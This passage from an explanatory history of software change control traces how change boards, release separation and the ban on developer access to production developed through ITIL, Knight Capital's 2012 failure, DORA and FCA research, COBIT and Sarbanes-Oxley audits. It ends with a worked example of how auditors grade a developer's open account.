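2. A change manager logs the request and decides how much scrutiny it needs. He could approve a small, familiar change himself, but this one affects every pensioner.
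3. He assesses the impact with the help of a configuration management database, which IBM's *What is the IT Infrastructure Library (ITIL)?* describes as the central authority on an organization's programs, hardware and documents. It shows that the program that prints payment letters reads the same file. Nobody had thought of the letters.
4. The change advisory board meets. A programmer, an operator, the payments manager and someone from the help desk discuss what would happen if the change failed, and what else is due that week.
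5. The change manager authorizes the work and puts it on a published schedule, well away from the monthly pay run.
6. Programmers build the new version and testers try it. They also write a back-out plan, which sets out how to return to the old version, and rehearse it.
7. Release staff put the tested version into the definitive software library and install it from there.
8. Two weeks later, the change manager reviews whether the banks accepted the files and the letters still print.

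The definitive software library holds the authorized versions of software, much like the program library that IBM wanted clerks to count every day. *Release Management* (2007), a set of study notes on ITIL, treats it as one logical location even if the software is physically stored in several places. The notes also distinguish development, testing, live and archive versions. The pensions office would need the archive version if the banks rejected its files.

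As its name implies, the board was supposed to advise the person who decided, but in practice it often made the decisions itself. *#IBMi Software Release Management* (Litten, 2012) defines the board as the stakeholders who assess whether to go ahead with each request, set its priority and assign it to a release.

### Did ITIL bar developers from releasing their own work?

The board at the pensions office can approve the new format without knowing whether an operator installed Tuesday's version or Monday's. ITIL therefore put approving a change and releasing it under different processes. CCTA published an 89-page booklet on software control and distribution in 1991. *Release Management* classes that activity as operational work, and change management as the control over it. Release staff also oversaw the build.

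Separate processes don't require separate people, however, and ITIL seems never to have had a general ban on developers promoting their own programs. An organization that took every release from the definitive software library would get much of the protection of such a ban, because the version on a programmer's own machine would never go straight into production. But a department with three technical staff could make one of them programmer, change manager and release manager, and he could follow the whole process alone. ITIL offered guidance and its certificates go to individuals, so no ITIL inspector would have stopped this.

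Later editions of ITIL moved further from the idea of a gate. ITIL 4, published in 2019, first called the process "change control" and then settled on "change enablement", with the stated aim of making as many successful changes as possible. It uses the term "change authority" for whoever has the power to approve a given type of change, which can be a board, a manager or a colleague of the person who wrote the change. It also separates deployment, which moves software into production, from release, which makes a feature available to users. A bank can deploy a new payments screen on Monday with the screen switched off, and release it on Friday.

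ITIL's current edition, Version 5, keeps the names of ITIL 4's 34 practices, and revised guides to many of them were expected in the second half of 2026, according to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained*. The Version 5 training scheme still lists change enablement, deployment management and release management separately (ITSM.tools, *ITIL (Version 5)*).

### What a second person catches and what a handover loses

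A second person helps because he doesn't share all of the author's assumptions. The programmer at the pensions office has spent a month thinking about banks and may not think of the letters, which the operator on the board remembers. But the reviewer needs to see the change itself, not only a form about it.

Each handover also creates chances for error. For example, the programmer may know that the new version needs a setting changed first but forget to write that down, so the release operator follows the instructions and leaves the setting as it was. The board may also assume that the tester looked at the code, when the tester was relying on the board to look at the risks.

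Board review and a separate release team can together add more faults than they remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault. A colleague who reads the code catches 30 of them, while a board that sees only a one-page summary catches five, leaving 45. If handing the work to a separate release team then spoils one change in every hundred, it adds ten faults. The total is 55, five more than with neither the board nor the handover.

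Waiting for a board's approval can also make failures harder to fix. If a board meets once a month, changes pile up and go live together. When each has a 2% chance of failing, a release of 20 has about a 33% chance of containing at least one failure. The expected number of failures is the same as if the 20 had been released separately, but staff must work out which change broke the service, and undoing it may mean undoing the other 19.

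### Knight Capital's eighth server

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because one technician had missed one computer. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (The SEC is the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.)

Knight sent orders to the stock exchanges through a router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. When a customer wanted to buy shares, SMARS split this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. It had once done some of this with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares SMARS had already bought, and nobody retested Power Peg afterwards. If Power Peg ran after that change, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent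 order had been filled.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers meant to delete Power Peg and put new code in its place. They reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, changing the meaning of "yes" from "use Power Peg" to "use the new code".

Knight installed the new version in stages, starting on July 27. A technician copied it to only seven of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

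When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still ran the old code, in which "yes" started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades totaling more than 397 million shares, losing the firm roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had received a warning. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them.

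The staff then made things worse by removing the new code, which they suspected was at fault, from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old version while orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes", so all eight were now running Power Peg. A back-out plan is supposed to prevent this. The old version had been safe in June, when nobody was sending that flag, but a rehearsal with August's orders should have shown that it no longer was.

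A change advisory board could have approved the new trading program with no way of knowing that a copy would fail four days later. Separating developers from production wouldn't have helped much either. The SEC doesn't say whether the technician had written any of the code, but a release operator with no programming duties can miss a server just as easily. When one person writes the code and another installs it, each can still make mistakes that nobody else sees.

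Knight needed a second person to check the work. The SEC thought a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the whole event. A program that compared the software on all eight servers would have done this with less effort and no lapses in attention. An automatic limit would also have contained the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

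Knight also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using test data from a weekend disaster exercise after the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask where else something similar could happen. SEC (2013) reports a $12 million penalty for the events of August 2012, much less than the trading loss.

### What DORA's surveys found

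Knight is only one case, and cases in which a reviewer stopped a disaster don't make the news. The best-known attempt to study the question more broadly comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that joined Google Cloud in 2018. DevOps means having the same people, or closely joined teams, write software and run it, which is roughly the arrangement that mainframe data centers had ended.

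*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book based on DORA's earlier surveys, reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. The book concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) tested the point again with almost 1,000 respondents. They answered questions about their approval process and about four measures of performance:

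- how often they put changes into production
- how long a change took to get there once a programmer had committed it
- how long they took to restore service after a failure
- what percentage of changes failed and needed a fix

DORA then sorted the teams into four performance groups, from low to elite. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a board or senior manager. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It found support for the idea that more approvals slow work, which leads to larger, less frequent releases and then to more failures. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

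For several reasons, these findings do not prove that boards don't work, although people still cite them that way seven years later.

The 2.6 figure is partly a result of the method. Time waiting for a board counts toward the time a change takes to reach production, and slow delivery is part of what makes a team a low performer, so we would expect boards to go with low performance on this definition. The ratio also makes the difference sound larger than it is. Only about 12% of respondents were low performers, and most people with a board were not. If half of all respondents had formal approval (DORA doesn't give the share), about 17% of those would have been low performers, against 7% of the rest.

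The measure of failure was also too coarse to show much. DORA asked people to choose a range, and the lowest was 0–15%. If a board had halved a team's failures from 4% of changes to 2%, the team would have chosen the same range before and after.

The survey can't show whether boards or failures came first, because DORA surveyed everyone at a single moment and couldn't observe a team before and after it acquired a board. DORA also notes that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. If so, failures cause boards, and the survey would show the two together even if every board did some good. Size could produce the same pattern, since DORA found that organizations with more than 5,000 employees did worse, and those organizations presumably have the most boards.

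DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so they weren't a random sample. It admits that this probably limited the sample to people who already knew about DevOps. The 3% margin of error it quotes doesn't account for this problem. DORA also writes in one sentence of the 2019 text that earlier research found heavyweight approval "negatively correlated with change failure rates". Taken literally, this would mean that such approval was associated with fewer failures. It is probably a mistake, since it contradicts both the book and the paragraph that follows it.

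None of this shows that boards prevent errors. It was already up to their defenders to prove that they do, and a survey showing no benefit is some evidence against boards, though weak.

DORA would replace the board with a colleague on the same team, who reads each change before it joins the shared code. Forsgren and colleagues argue that this satisfies segregation of duties, so long as the reviewer had no part in writing the change and changes reach production only through an automated pipeline. The pipeline is a program that builds, tests and installs the approved code. In effect it does the release operator's job, and it would not have skipped the eighth server unless someone had left that server off its list. The developer can start a release but can't choose what goes into it, provided he can't edit the pipeline on his own.

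### What DORA has found since

DORA's advice hasn't changed, and its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 results. It says boards work poorly because people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do. It also warns against sending every change through the same process, because reviewers then have less attention for the risky ones.

More recent surveys have mostly covered other topics, such as AI use. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Teams that used more AI got more changes into production, but their releases were less stable, meaning that more of them failed or needed unplanned repairs. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, noted that the year before, AI use had gone with both slower delivery and less stable releases.

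According to RedMonk, DORA also replaced its four performance groups that year with seven team profiles, which account for burnout and friction as well as speed. One profile is "constrained by process". Nobody can update the 2.6 figure directly, because DORA no longer has a low-performer category.

### A million changes at British financial firms

For *Implementing technology change*, published in February 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) collected figures from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms on more than a million changes they made in 2019.

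About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident. Among changes the firms classed as major, 3.8% did (2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes). Both rates would fall into DORA's lowest bracket. Boards were one of the main controls on major changes, and they approved over 90% of those they reviewed. Some firms' boards had rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether such boards gave any assurance, and suggested that many worked more like flight control, keeping changes from interfering with each other.

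The workload may explain this. The figures come to about 57 major changes per firm per week, so a single board that met for two hours a week would have had about two minutes for each, though large firms probably had several boards.

But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is useless. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 50, ten of which would have caused incidents. If 3.8% of the other 950 cause incidents, that makes about 36. The board has approved 95% of the changes and still prevented more than a fifth of the incidents. It may also prevent incidents without rejecting anything, because programmers who have to explain their back-out plan to a board are more likely to have one. The FCA's data can't show whether this happens. They also don't show that boards make major changes riskier, since firms send changes to the board because they are complicated.

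The review's other findings partly support both sides. Firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures, as DORA would predict. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year also did better, which might support the case for boards, although the finding is about how long the arrangements had lasted, not how strict they were. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA thought its sample too small to draw a conclusion. The FCA also counted peer review, DORA's preferred substitute for boards, among the manual methods prone to human error.

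### When is a board worth its cost?

Defenders of boards usually point out, correctly, that DORA's surveys show only correlation. They also argue that a bank should accept a slower process because a failure there costs far more than a failure at a website.

DORA partly answers this. It found no sign that regulated industries such as finance had to perform worse, and inferred that they can be both fast and stable. But its change fail rate doesn't measure how much a failure would cost a bank, because it counts Knight's 45 minutes of faulty trading and a misspelled menu as one failure each.

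Suppose it costs $5,000 in staff time and delay to put one change through a board. At a photo-sharing site where a failed change costs $20,000, the board would have to lower the chance of failure by 25 percentage points to pay for itself, which is impossible if only 4% of changes fail. At a broker where a failure could cost $10 million, the board would have to lower the chance by only 0.05 percentage points, which means preventing one failure in every 2,000 changes. No survey of 1,000 people or 23 firms could detect an effect that small.

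This argument supports careful review of a broker's most dangerous changes, but it only weakly supports sending them all to a board, because the same calculation applies to every other control. A second technician who spent ten minutes checking Knight's eight servers would have been worth far more than his wages, and he wouldn't have delayed anything. The calculation also depends on the board lowering the risk. If the board delays changes until they go out in large batches, or holds up an urgent repair, it may raise the risk slightly, and when a failure costs $10 million, even a slight increase is expensive.

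A board can notice conflicts that a code reviewer usually can't, such as two teams planning to change the same system on the same night, or the pensions office planning to switch formats on the day it pays people. Even DORA would keep boards for this kind of coordination, and for decisions such as whether to launch on time with a known risk. These jobs require people who know the business and the calendar, but they don't have to be able to read the code.

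## How did auditors write the rule into COBIT?

Auditors became interested in programmers' access because they had to decide how far to trust the computer's figures. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that a company paid its workers $5 million last year. If nobody could have altered the payroll program without approval, he can recalculate a small sample of paychecks. If a programmer could have changed it at any time, correct paychecks in June are little evidence that November's were correct, so he has to test many more.

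The AICPA's *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977) warned that programmers and operators might be able to change accounting records without leaving a trace. If a company didn't control access to those records, they might be weak audit evidence. Auditors distrust such records only because of possible fraud or error, so this isn't really a fourth reason for the separation rule. But it explains why people outside the data center began to check whether companies followed the practice that Davis had described in 1968.

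### General controls enter the audit

US auditing standards distinguished accounting controls, which protect assets and keep financial records reliable, from administrative controls, such as records of which customers a salesman has visited. Auditors had to study only the accounting controls. *Changing Definitions of Internal Control and Information Systems Integrity* (Moeller, 1997) reports that early computers counted as an administrative matter. A company's rules about who could touch its programs might therefore fall outside the audit.

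The AICPA standard *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974), usually called SAS No. 3, divided computer controls into general controls and application controls, a distinction that auditors still use. The same division appears in AICPA's *Audits of service-center-produced records* (1980), a guide first published in 1974 for auditors whose clients sent their data to outside computer centers.

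The guide covers the separation rule under two of its general controls. Under "plan of organization", the auditor determines how programmers' and operators' access to files, programs and equipment affects accounting control. Under "controls over program changes", the auditor evaluates who authorizes changes, whether the documentation records them chronologically, and how the center tests them.

Neither part sets a minimum standard for companies. If programmers installed their own changes, the auditor could rely less on the computer and test more transactions. He might not need to review the computer center at all if the company's own checks would catch any serious error. The AICPA warned its members that they might have to justify departing from the guide, but this put pressure on auditors rather than on the companies they audited.

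General controls soon became a routine part of audits. AICPA's *Auditor's study and evaluation of internal control in EDP systems* (1976), a draft guide to applying SAS No. 3 circulated that March, outlined typical tests. From January 1980 GAO required auditors of government organizations to review general controls and, separately, application controls. AICPA then proposed to replace SAS No. 3, because its standards board believed that auditors considered computers at the same time as the other things that affect an audit, and in much the same way. The replacement was AICPA's *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements* (1984).

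### A legal duty that didn't mention computers

In December 1977 Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, after investigations that followed Watergate had uncovered corporate bribes and other questionable payments. The act made managers legally responsible for internal accounting controls for the first time, according to Moeller. It applies to companies with securities registered with the SEC. Their controls must give reasonable assurance of four things:

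- Transactions follow management's authorization.
- The company records them well enough to prepare its financial statements and account for its assets.
- People have access to assets only as management has authorized.
- Someone compares the recorded assets with the actual ones at reasonable intervals.

Congress took this list word for word from AICPA's definition of accounting control, and the list does not specifically mention information systems. An auditor could argue that the third item covers a programmer who can alter the payroll program, because that programmer has access to the company's cash. But the act lets management authorize that access, and "reasonable assurance" lets management weigh the cost of a control against the risk. The act therefore gave companies a reason to examine their programmers' access but did not require them to remove it.

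Many large companies responded by documenting their controls at length. They usually gave the job to their internal auditors, who often wrote little about computer systems unless they had computer specialists on staff. Legal action under these provisions was relatively minor, and managers lost interest.

### The 1977 study of what companies did

In April 1977, the Institute of Internal Auditors published a much more detailed source, *Systems Auditability and Control*, a set of three reports for executives, system designers and internal auditors. The fullest contemporary account is EDP Analyzer's *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control* (1977), an issue of a newsletter for data processing managers.

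IBM funded the study with a $500,000 grant, and SRI, which had also supported Donn Parker's collection of computer crimes, carried it out. SRI sent questionnaires to 500 US organizations and got replies from 283. It later visited 45 organizations in the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan. The reports describe about 290 controls that the researchers found in use. They list "separation of duties" as a category for computer centers and "program change control" separately, under system development.

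The study recorded companies' practices but couldn't show how well they worked. SRI found that auditors and data processing staff at the organizations it contacted had done almost no thorough comparison of costs and benefits. It also tried its list on four real systems and found some apparent gaps in their controls. The companies' managers replied that the missing controls would cost more than they were worth.

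The US questionnaires also went only to organizations that spent at least $22,000 a month on equipment rental, because the researchers expected more meaningful practices there. On Davis's 1968 scale, such an organization would already have had separate analysts, programmers and operators. A small company that used the list as a standard would be comparing itself with companies that had far more staff.

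Executives, data processing managers and auditors all gave errors and omissions, improper controls and inadequate system design as their main concerns. EDP Analyzer added that auditors didn't claim their controls would detect fraud, though good controls might discourage it. The study had deliberately left computer crime and security to other researchers, so it isn't a fair test of how much fraud mattered. But it suggests that the people who wanted these controls were at least as concerned about mistakes as about fraud.

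The newsletter supported this emphasis with another set of GAO findings, about federal computers that issued payments and orders without anyone reviewing them. In 30 of 32 cases, the program used incomplete, inappropriate or wrong decision criteria. In 24 cases, its logic didn't match what the user had asked for. One Veterans Administration program filled in missing information with standard values and overpaid trainees by about $700,000, equal to roughly a third of the total losses in GAO's 69 computer crime cases.

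Having someone other than the developer install the program wouldn't have prevented that overpayment. Computer professionals who answered GAO's questionnaire recommended that auditors, or others independent of the designers and users, review such a program before it went into use. Their advice supports independent review more than it supports a separate installer.

### What a control objective is

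The EDP Auditors Association, now ISACA, had its own guide called *Control Objectives*. The name carried over into COBIT, short for Control Objectives for Information and related Technology. *COBIT* (2006), a set of lecture slides, dates the first edition to April 1996 and later ones to 1998, 2000 and 2005. The slides list the IT Governance Institute as the first publisher, but ISACA founded it only in 1998, so the first publisher was presumably ISACA's research foundation.

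Auditors remained closely involved. *COBIT Control Practices*, a later companion volume from the IT Governance Institute, lists many certified information systems auditors among its workshop participants and expert reviewers, from firms such as Ernst & Young and banks such as Dexia.

A control objective is a result a company should achieve, while a procedure is a set of steps for achieving it. "Only tested and approved programs run in production" is an objective. "The release operator checks the approval form and then installs the program" is a procedure, and another company could meet the same objective with an automated pipeline.

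COBIT's third edition had 34 high-level control objectives, one for each IT process, divided into 318 detailed ones. A separate book, the IT Governance Institute's *COBIT Audit Guidelines*, suggested how an auditor might check each high-level objective and demonstrate the risk if the company hadn't met it. The institute later included a list of IT control objectives in its guide to Sarbanes-Oxley.

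### Does COBIT forbid developers to promote code?

COBIT 4.1's description of how to manage changes, a process labeled AI6, doesn't forbid developers from installing their own changes in production. ISACA's *Auditing IT Risk Associated With Change Management and Application Development* quotes the central requirement: "Changes are logged, assessed and authorized prior to implementation". Afterwards, somebody reviews them against what the company had planned. The description also covers emergency fixes, but it doesn't specify who must or must not install a change. A programmer who logged his overtime correction, got it authorized and then installed it himself would meet the quoted requirement.

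Auditors had a more specific version of the rule years earlier. In *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* (1982), Ian Gilhooley assigned the job of moving programs into production to a computer services group, separate from the programmers. He worried that programmers who could reach live data could commit fraud.

| Text | What it asks for | Who promotes the program |
|---|---|---|
| AICPA's service-center guide, 1974 | The auditor evaluates how the center authorizes, documents and tests program changes | Not specified |
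| *A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing*, 1982 | Staff authorize, test and approve each change, then move it in a controlled way | The computer services group |
| COBIT 4.1, process AI6 | Staff log, assess and authorize each change, then review the result | Not specified |
| GAO's *FISCAM*, 2026 | Programmers have no access to production | Someone other than the programmer |

An auditor can get the separation rule from COBIT 4.1 only by combining AI6 with PO4, which covers segregation of duties, and AI7, which covers moving software into production. COBIT 2019 covers changes and their move into production in BAI06 and BAI07. Inferring the rule this way is reasonable, though an automated pipeline like the one DORA recommends could serve the same purpose.

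### How an objective becomes a fixed test

*A Practical Guide to EDP Auditing* called goals such as protecting the integrity of data "too broad to be auditable", because every part of a data processing department contributes to them but none fully achieves them. It instead offered 120 narrower audit objectives, arranged by department so that each audit would deal with a definite group of employees. They include reviewing the organization chart for separation of duties, reviewing programmers' use of private program libraries, and testing how staff maintain the production library.

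The book told auditors to drop any item that didn't apply and to ask managers about the rest. If the managers disagreed about an item, the auditor could use his own judgment or leave it in to be safe. The book also warned that senior managers often approved the whole list without understanding it. A list compiled this way tends to keep doubtful items.

Auditors then turn each item into a yes-or-no question. *Information Technology*, a checklist from the University of Toledo's internal auditors, includes the objective that staff test changes and implement them properly. A question under that objective is whether the organization uses library software to keep untested programs out of production.

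A company without such software could meet the objective by having a single clerk control the production library and install nothing without reading the test results, but it would still have to answer no. A company with the software could answer yes even if its testers marked every program as tested without running it.

Auditors who turn an objective into a checklist also make choices that the objective leaves open. One question on Toledo's checklist is whether user departments approve all program changes except corrections of programming errors. Under that exception, the payroll manager wouldn't have had to approve the overtime correction. Another auditor could have started from the same objective and asked about every change.

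The separation rule is well suited to a checklist. An auditor can compare a list of programmers with a list of people who can write to the production library, finish in an afternoon, and show the result to anyone who questions it. Finding out whether the reviewers understood the code they approved would take much longer, and two auditors might disagree about the answer. The ease of checking access probably helped make the ban on developer access a standard test, even though the quality of the review may matter more for preventing mistakes.

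### Why auditors wanted a uniform standard

Auditors also had a legal reason for wanting common criteria. In 1978 the Cohen Commission, set up by the AICPA, recommended that managers publish a statement on their company's internal controls and that auditors give an opinion on it. According to Moeller, auditors worried that companies would use the same words to mean different things. An auditor who agreed with a company that its controls were "adequate" could face criticism or a lawsuit if a serious weakness later came to light.

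In 1979 the SEC proposed requiring companies to report on their internal controls, but it soon dropped the idea, partly because people disagreed about what internal control meant. Five accounting and auditing organizations, known together as COSO, published a common definition in 1992, and the AICPA adopted it in its standards.

This history explains why auditors wanted a shared definition of internal control, but it doesn't show that a ban on developer access was the right test to base on that definition. Auditors presumably liked a fixed test for a similar reason, since an auditor who has asked the same questions as his colleagues is easier to defend in court.

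An auditor doesn't have to base the result on this test alone. EDP Analyzer called other people's checklists a good starting point for beginners, but noted that auditors commonly extended and changed them as they worked. An auditor who finds a programmer's name on both lists can still look for a compensating control, such as an independent review of every installed change.

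## Why did developer access become a common Sarbanes-Oxley finding?

Before 2002, an auditor who found programmers with access to production could do more testing, and investors would probably never hear about it. Congress changed this when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after a series of corporate scandals. Section 404 of the act required companies to report every year on whether their controls over financial reporting worked.

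Section 404 requires managers to accept responsibility for these controls and assess whether they were effective at the end of the company's financial year. The company's outside auditor must then report on that assessment. The section doesn't mention computers, software or developers.

Managers nevertheless had a strong reason to worry about developers. According to the IT Governance Institute's *IT Control Objectives for Sarbanes-Oxley* (2004), managers may not call their controls effective if the company has even one material weakness, the most serious kind of control deficiency. They must also disclose every material weakness that exists at year-end. If they find one earlier in the year, they can still report effective controls at year-end, provided they fix it and test the fix for long enough. It was often easier to remove a developer's access during the year than to argue about it at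 year-end.

### From the statute to the developer's account

The Act made the PCAOB, a new regulator, responsible for the standards that auditors follow. Its *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which the board approved in March 2004, required auditors to test the IT general controls on which other controls depend. The standard named four areas to consider, including program development and access to programs and data. It did not specify which controls a company needed in each area, and the board wrote that internal control was not "one-size-fits-all".

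The IT Governance Institute filled the gap with its guide. Some readers of the draft it circulated in October 2003 thought there were too many controls, while others wanted more. Readers most often asked for advice on what IT controls over financial reporting should look like and how much testing they needed. The final version matched 12 COBIT objectives to the PCAOB's four areas and added examples of controls and tests. The contributors included Deloitte, Ernst & Young and KPMG, firms that would also carry out the audits.

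The example control for promotion is to "restrict migration of programs to production only by authorized individuals". A company could meet that wording by authorizing its developers. The separation rule appears only in the suggested test, in which the auditor confirms that the company divides duties "between the staff responsible for moving a program into production and development staff".

In the guide, the IT Governance Institute also preferred controls that kept unauthorized programs out of production, and thought that finding them afterwards might not be good enough. This counted against a company that let developers install their own changes and reviewed the log each month, which GAO accepts for small companies.

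The Institute warned that neither the SEC nor the PCAOB had endorsed its guide and that the guide's objectives might exceed what the Act required. It said each company should adapt them with its auditor's advice, but companies had little time to do so. MC Press Online's *IT Coming of Age with New SOX Standards* reports that the SEC approved the auditing standard on June 18 and that the Institute released its final guide on July 4. The first companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after November 15, 2004, about 19 weeks later. Managers could avoid disputes with their auditors by using the Institute's list, which the auditors already knew.

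### What the auditor tests

The usual test has two parts, which for a billing program go roughly like this:

1. The auditor lists everyone who writes code for the program, including contractors.
2. He takes from the system itself a list of the accounts that can change the program in production, including shared and administrators' accounts.
3. He investigates any developer who can use an account on the second list.
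4. He takes a sample of the changes that staff made in production during the year and traces each one back to a request, test results and an approval.

In the last step, the auditor has to sample from the system's own record of what changed. If he sampled from the approved requests, he would never find a change that nobody had requested.

Even then, a sample is poor at finding a single bad change. If staff made 200 changes and one had no approval, a random sample of 25 has a 12.5% chance of including it. The access list is a rough check on the other 175 changes, because it shows who could have made an unapproved change, though not whether anyone did.

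Auditors also needed the access list to justify running fewer tests on automated controls. A clerk who checks invoices by hand may be less careful on some days than others, so an auditor has to test many examples. The IT Governance Institute put the number at 30 to 50 for a daily manual control and only several for an automated one. Those few tests are not enough if a developer could have changed the program between them.

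Companies that automated their controls to make audits cheaper therefore came to depend more on keeping developers out of production. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT Methodology* (2007) points out that companies should count the cost of testing the general controls before assuming that automation saves money.

Many companies failed the access test because their newer systems had never had a rule keeping developers out of production. By 2007, according to Dr. Dobb's, auditors were demanding mainframe-style production control from Java and Windows teams. The Institute of Internal Auditors found that programmers had access to production code most often in web applications. A company could have strictly controlled access to its mainframe since the 1970s and still failed because the three developers who had built its billing website also ran it.

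### How an open account gets a grade

A developer's name on the wrong list is only the start of the auditor's work. He also has to grade the deficiency, because the grade decides who hears about it. The PCAOB has used these grades, with slightly different definitions, since 2004:

- A control deficiency is a control that is missing, badly designed or not operating, so that staff may not prevent or detect a misstatement in time.
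- A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough for the people who oversee the company's financial reporting, usually the board's audit committee.
- A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors, will get into the financial statements without anyone catching it in time.

Nine large accounting firms agreed on a common way to assign these grades in *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004). The first version is dated October 28, only 18 days before the first companies' year-end, and the firms had a third version by December. IAS Plus' *Framework for evaluating internal control deficiencies* (2004) notes that the PCAOB did not endorse the framework. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency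 Assessment* (2008) later set out a ten-step method specifically for IT general controls. The following example uses that method.

A furniture maker has annual revenue of $400 million, and its auditor treats an error of $5 million as material. The billing program counts a sale as revenue only if it finds a matching shipping record. This check is an application control. Anna, a developer, maintains the program, and the auditor discovers that her account can also install new versions. If she removed the check in December, the program would count as revenue $12 million of orders that were still in the warehouse on December 31.

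The auditor first confirms that the account works and that he has understood the control correctly. He then identifies the control's objective, which is that only approved and tested changes reach production. The company may have achieved this by other means. If a manager each week compared every change in production with the approved requests, and Anna couldn't edit the record of changes, her access would probably remain a minor deficiency.

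If nobody made that comparison, the auditor works out which financial programs Anna could change, and finds that she could reach billing but not payroll. He also considers whether people would notice a bad change in the ordinary course of business. They would notice within a day if the program stopped printing invoices, but if it counted revenue two weeks early, the invoices would look normal and customers would have no reason to complain.

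So the auditor can no longer assume that the match worked all year, and has to ask whether another control would have caught the $12 million. The company's accountants compare each month's revenue with the value of the goods shipped and investigate any difference above $100,000. They take the shipping figures from the warehouse's own system, which Anna can't change. They would have noticed $12 million. Even if they missed an error of just under $100,000 every month, the total for the year would be less than $1.2 million, well below the $5 million that the auditor considers material.

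The same open account can therefore get any of the three grades:

| What the auditor finds besides Anna's access | Largest error likely to escape | Probable grade |
|---|---|---|
| A manager compares all production changes with approved requests every week | Little or none | Control deficiency |
| Nobody checks the changes, but accountants compare revenue with shipments every month | Under $1.2 million a year | Control deficiency or significant deficiency |
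| Nobody does either | $12 million | Material weakness |

In the middle case, the auditor and managers have to use judgment, because no formula separates a significant deficiency from a lesser one. They might tell the audit committee if Anna's access had lasted for years or if they had warned the company about it before.

The accountants' comparison is a compensating control, and the auditor can rely on it only with evidence that they did it. The comparison also has to be independent of the program at risk. If the accountants had used a shipping report from the billing program, Anna could have altered the report along with the revenue, and the two figures would still have agreed.

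### Why access alone need not be a material weakness

Under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5*, which replaced the first standard in 2007, a company can have a material weakness even if its financial statements contain no material error, because the grade depends on the error that its controls could have let through. If the auditor compared the billing program in production with the last approved version and found them identical, this would be good evidence that December's revenue was right, but it wouldn't determine the grade.

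A better defense is that the error would have been too small to matter, or that somebody would have caught it. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, three conditions must all be met for a failed general control to matter. The failure must defeat the control's objective, the defeated objective must put an application control or an important report at risk, and a failure there must allow a material misstatement to go unnoticed. Anna's access at the furniture maker meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the monthly comparison would catch a material misstatement.

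However, the company has to prove this. The Institute advises assessors to presume that the failure of a key control is a material weakness until they can show that it isn't. The reason is that a control is "key" only if the company needs it to prevent or detect material errors. An auditor who had listed the ban on developer access as a key control would therefore start by treating a failure of the ban as a material weakness, the most serious grade, and lower the grade only if the evidence supported it. This helps explain why a finding that often turned out to be minor could cause so much trouble.

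According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, further analysis often showed that the risk from programmers' access was low. A material error would probably be detected, and programmers usually had little to gain because they couldn't get at cash or similar assets.

The argument about motive is the weaker of the two. Anna gains nothing if the company counts revenue early, but a sales director whose bonus depends on revenue may gain a lot, and he could ask her to do it. The Institute itself lists managers' incentives to invent transactions among the things to consider. Anna could also disable the match by accident while repairing another part of the program, and without a separate tester or release operator, the change might run before anyone else looked at it.

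Several small deficiencies can also add up to a serious one. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' example, two unrelated controls each have a 10% chance of failing and causing a $1 million error. The chance of both errors happening is only 1%. But if both controls depend on programs that Anna can change, a single act or mistake of hers could defeat both, and the chance of a $2 million error could be as high as 10%. An open account is therefore more concerning when it gives access to many programs.

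Most of the cases that originally supported the separation rule involved too little money to have been material weaknesses. Neither Milo Bennett's overdraft nor the data processing manager's $40,000 would matter to a large bank's investors. Timothy Lloyd's logic bomb cost Omega far more, but a company that records such a loss correctly hasn't misstated its accounts. Section 404 covers theft and sabotage only where they could make the published figures wrong. A mistake in a program that processes every sale seems at least as likely to do that as a dishonest programmer.

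### How common was the finding?

People who worked on these audits agree that the finding was common. The Institute of Internal Auditors calls programmers' access to production code "a common deficiency in the first years" of Section 404. Gary Baker, who led Deloitte's IT governance practice in Canada, said in ESJ's *Seven Strategies for Compliance Change Management* (2007), "We often find organizations with developers having access to the production environment". Neither gave a number. Baker's firm sold advice on this problem, which gave him a reason to exaggerate it. The Institute had less reason to do so, since it went on to argue that the risk was often low.

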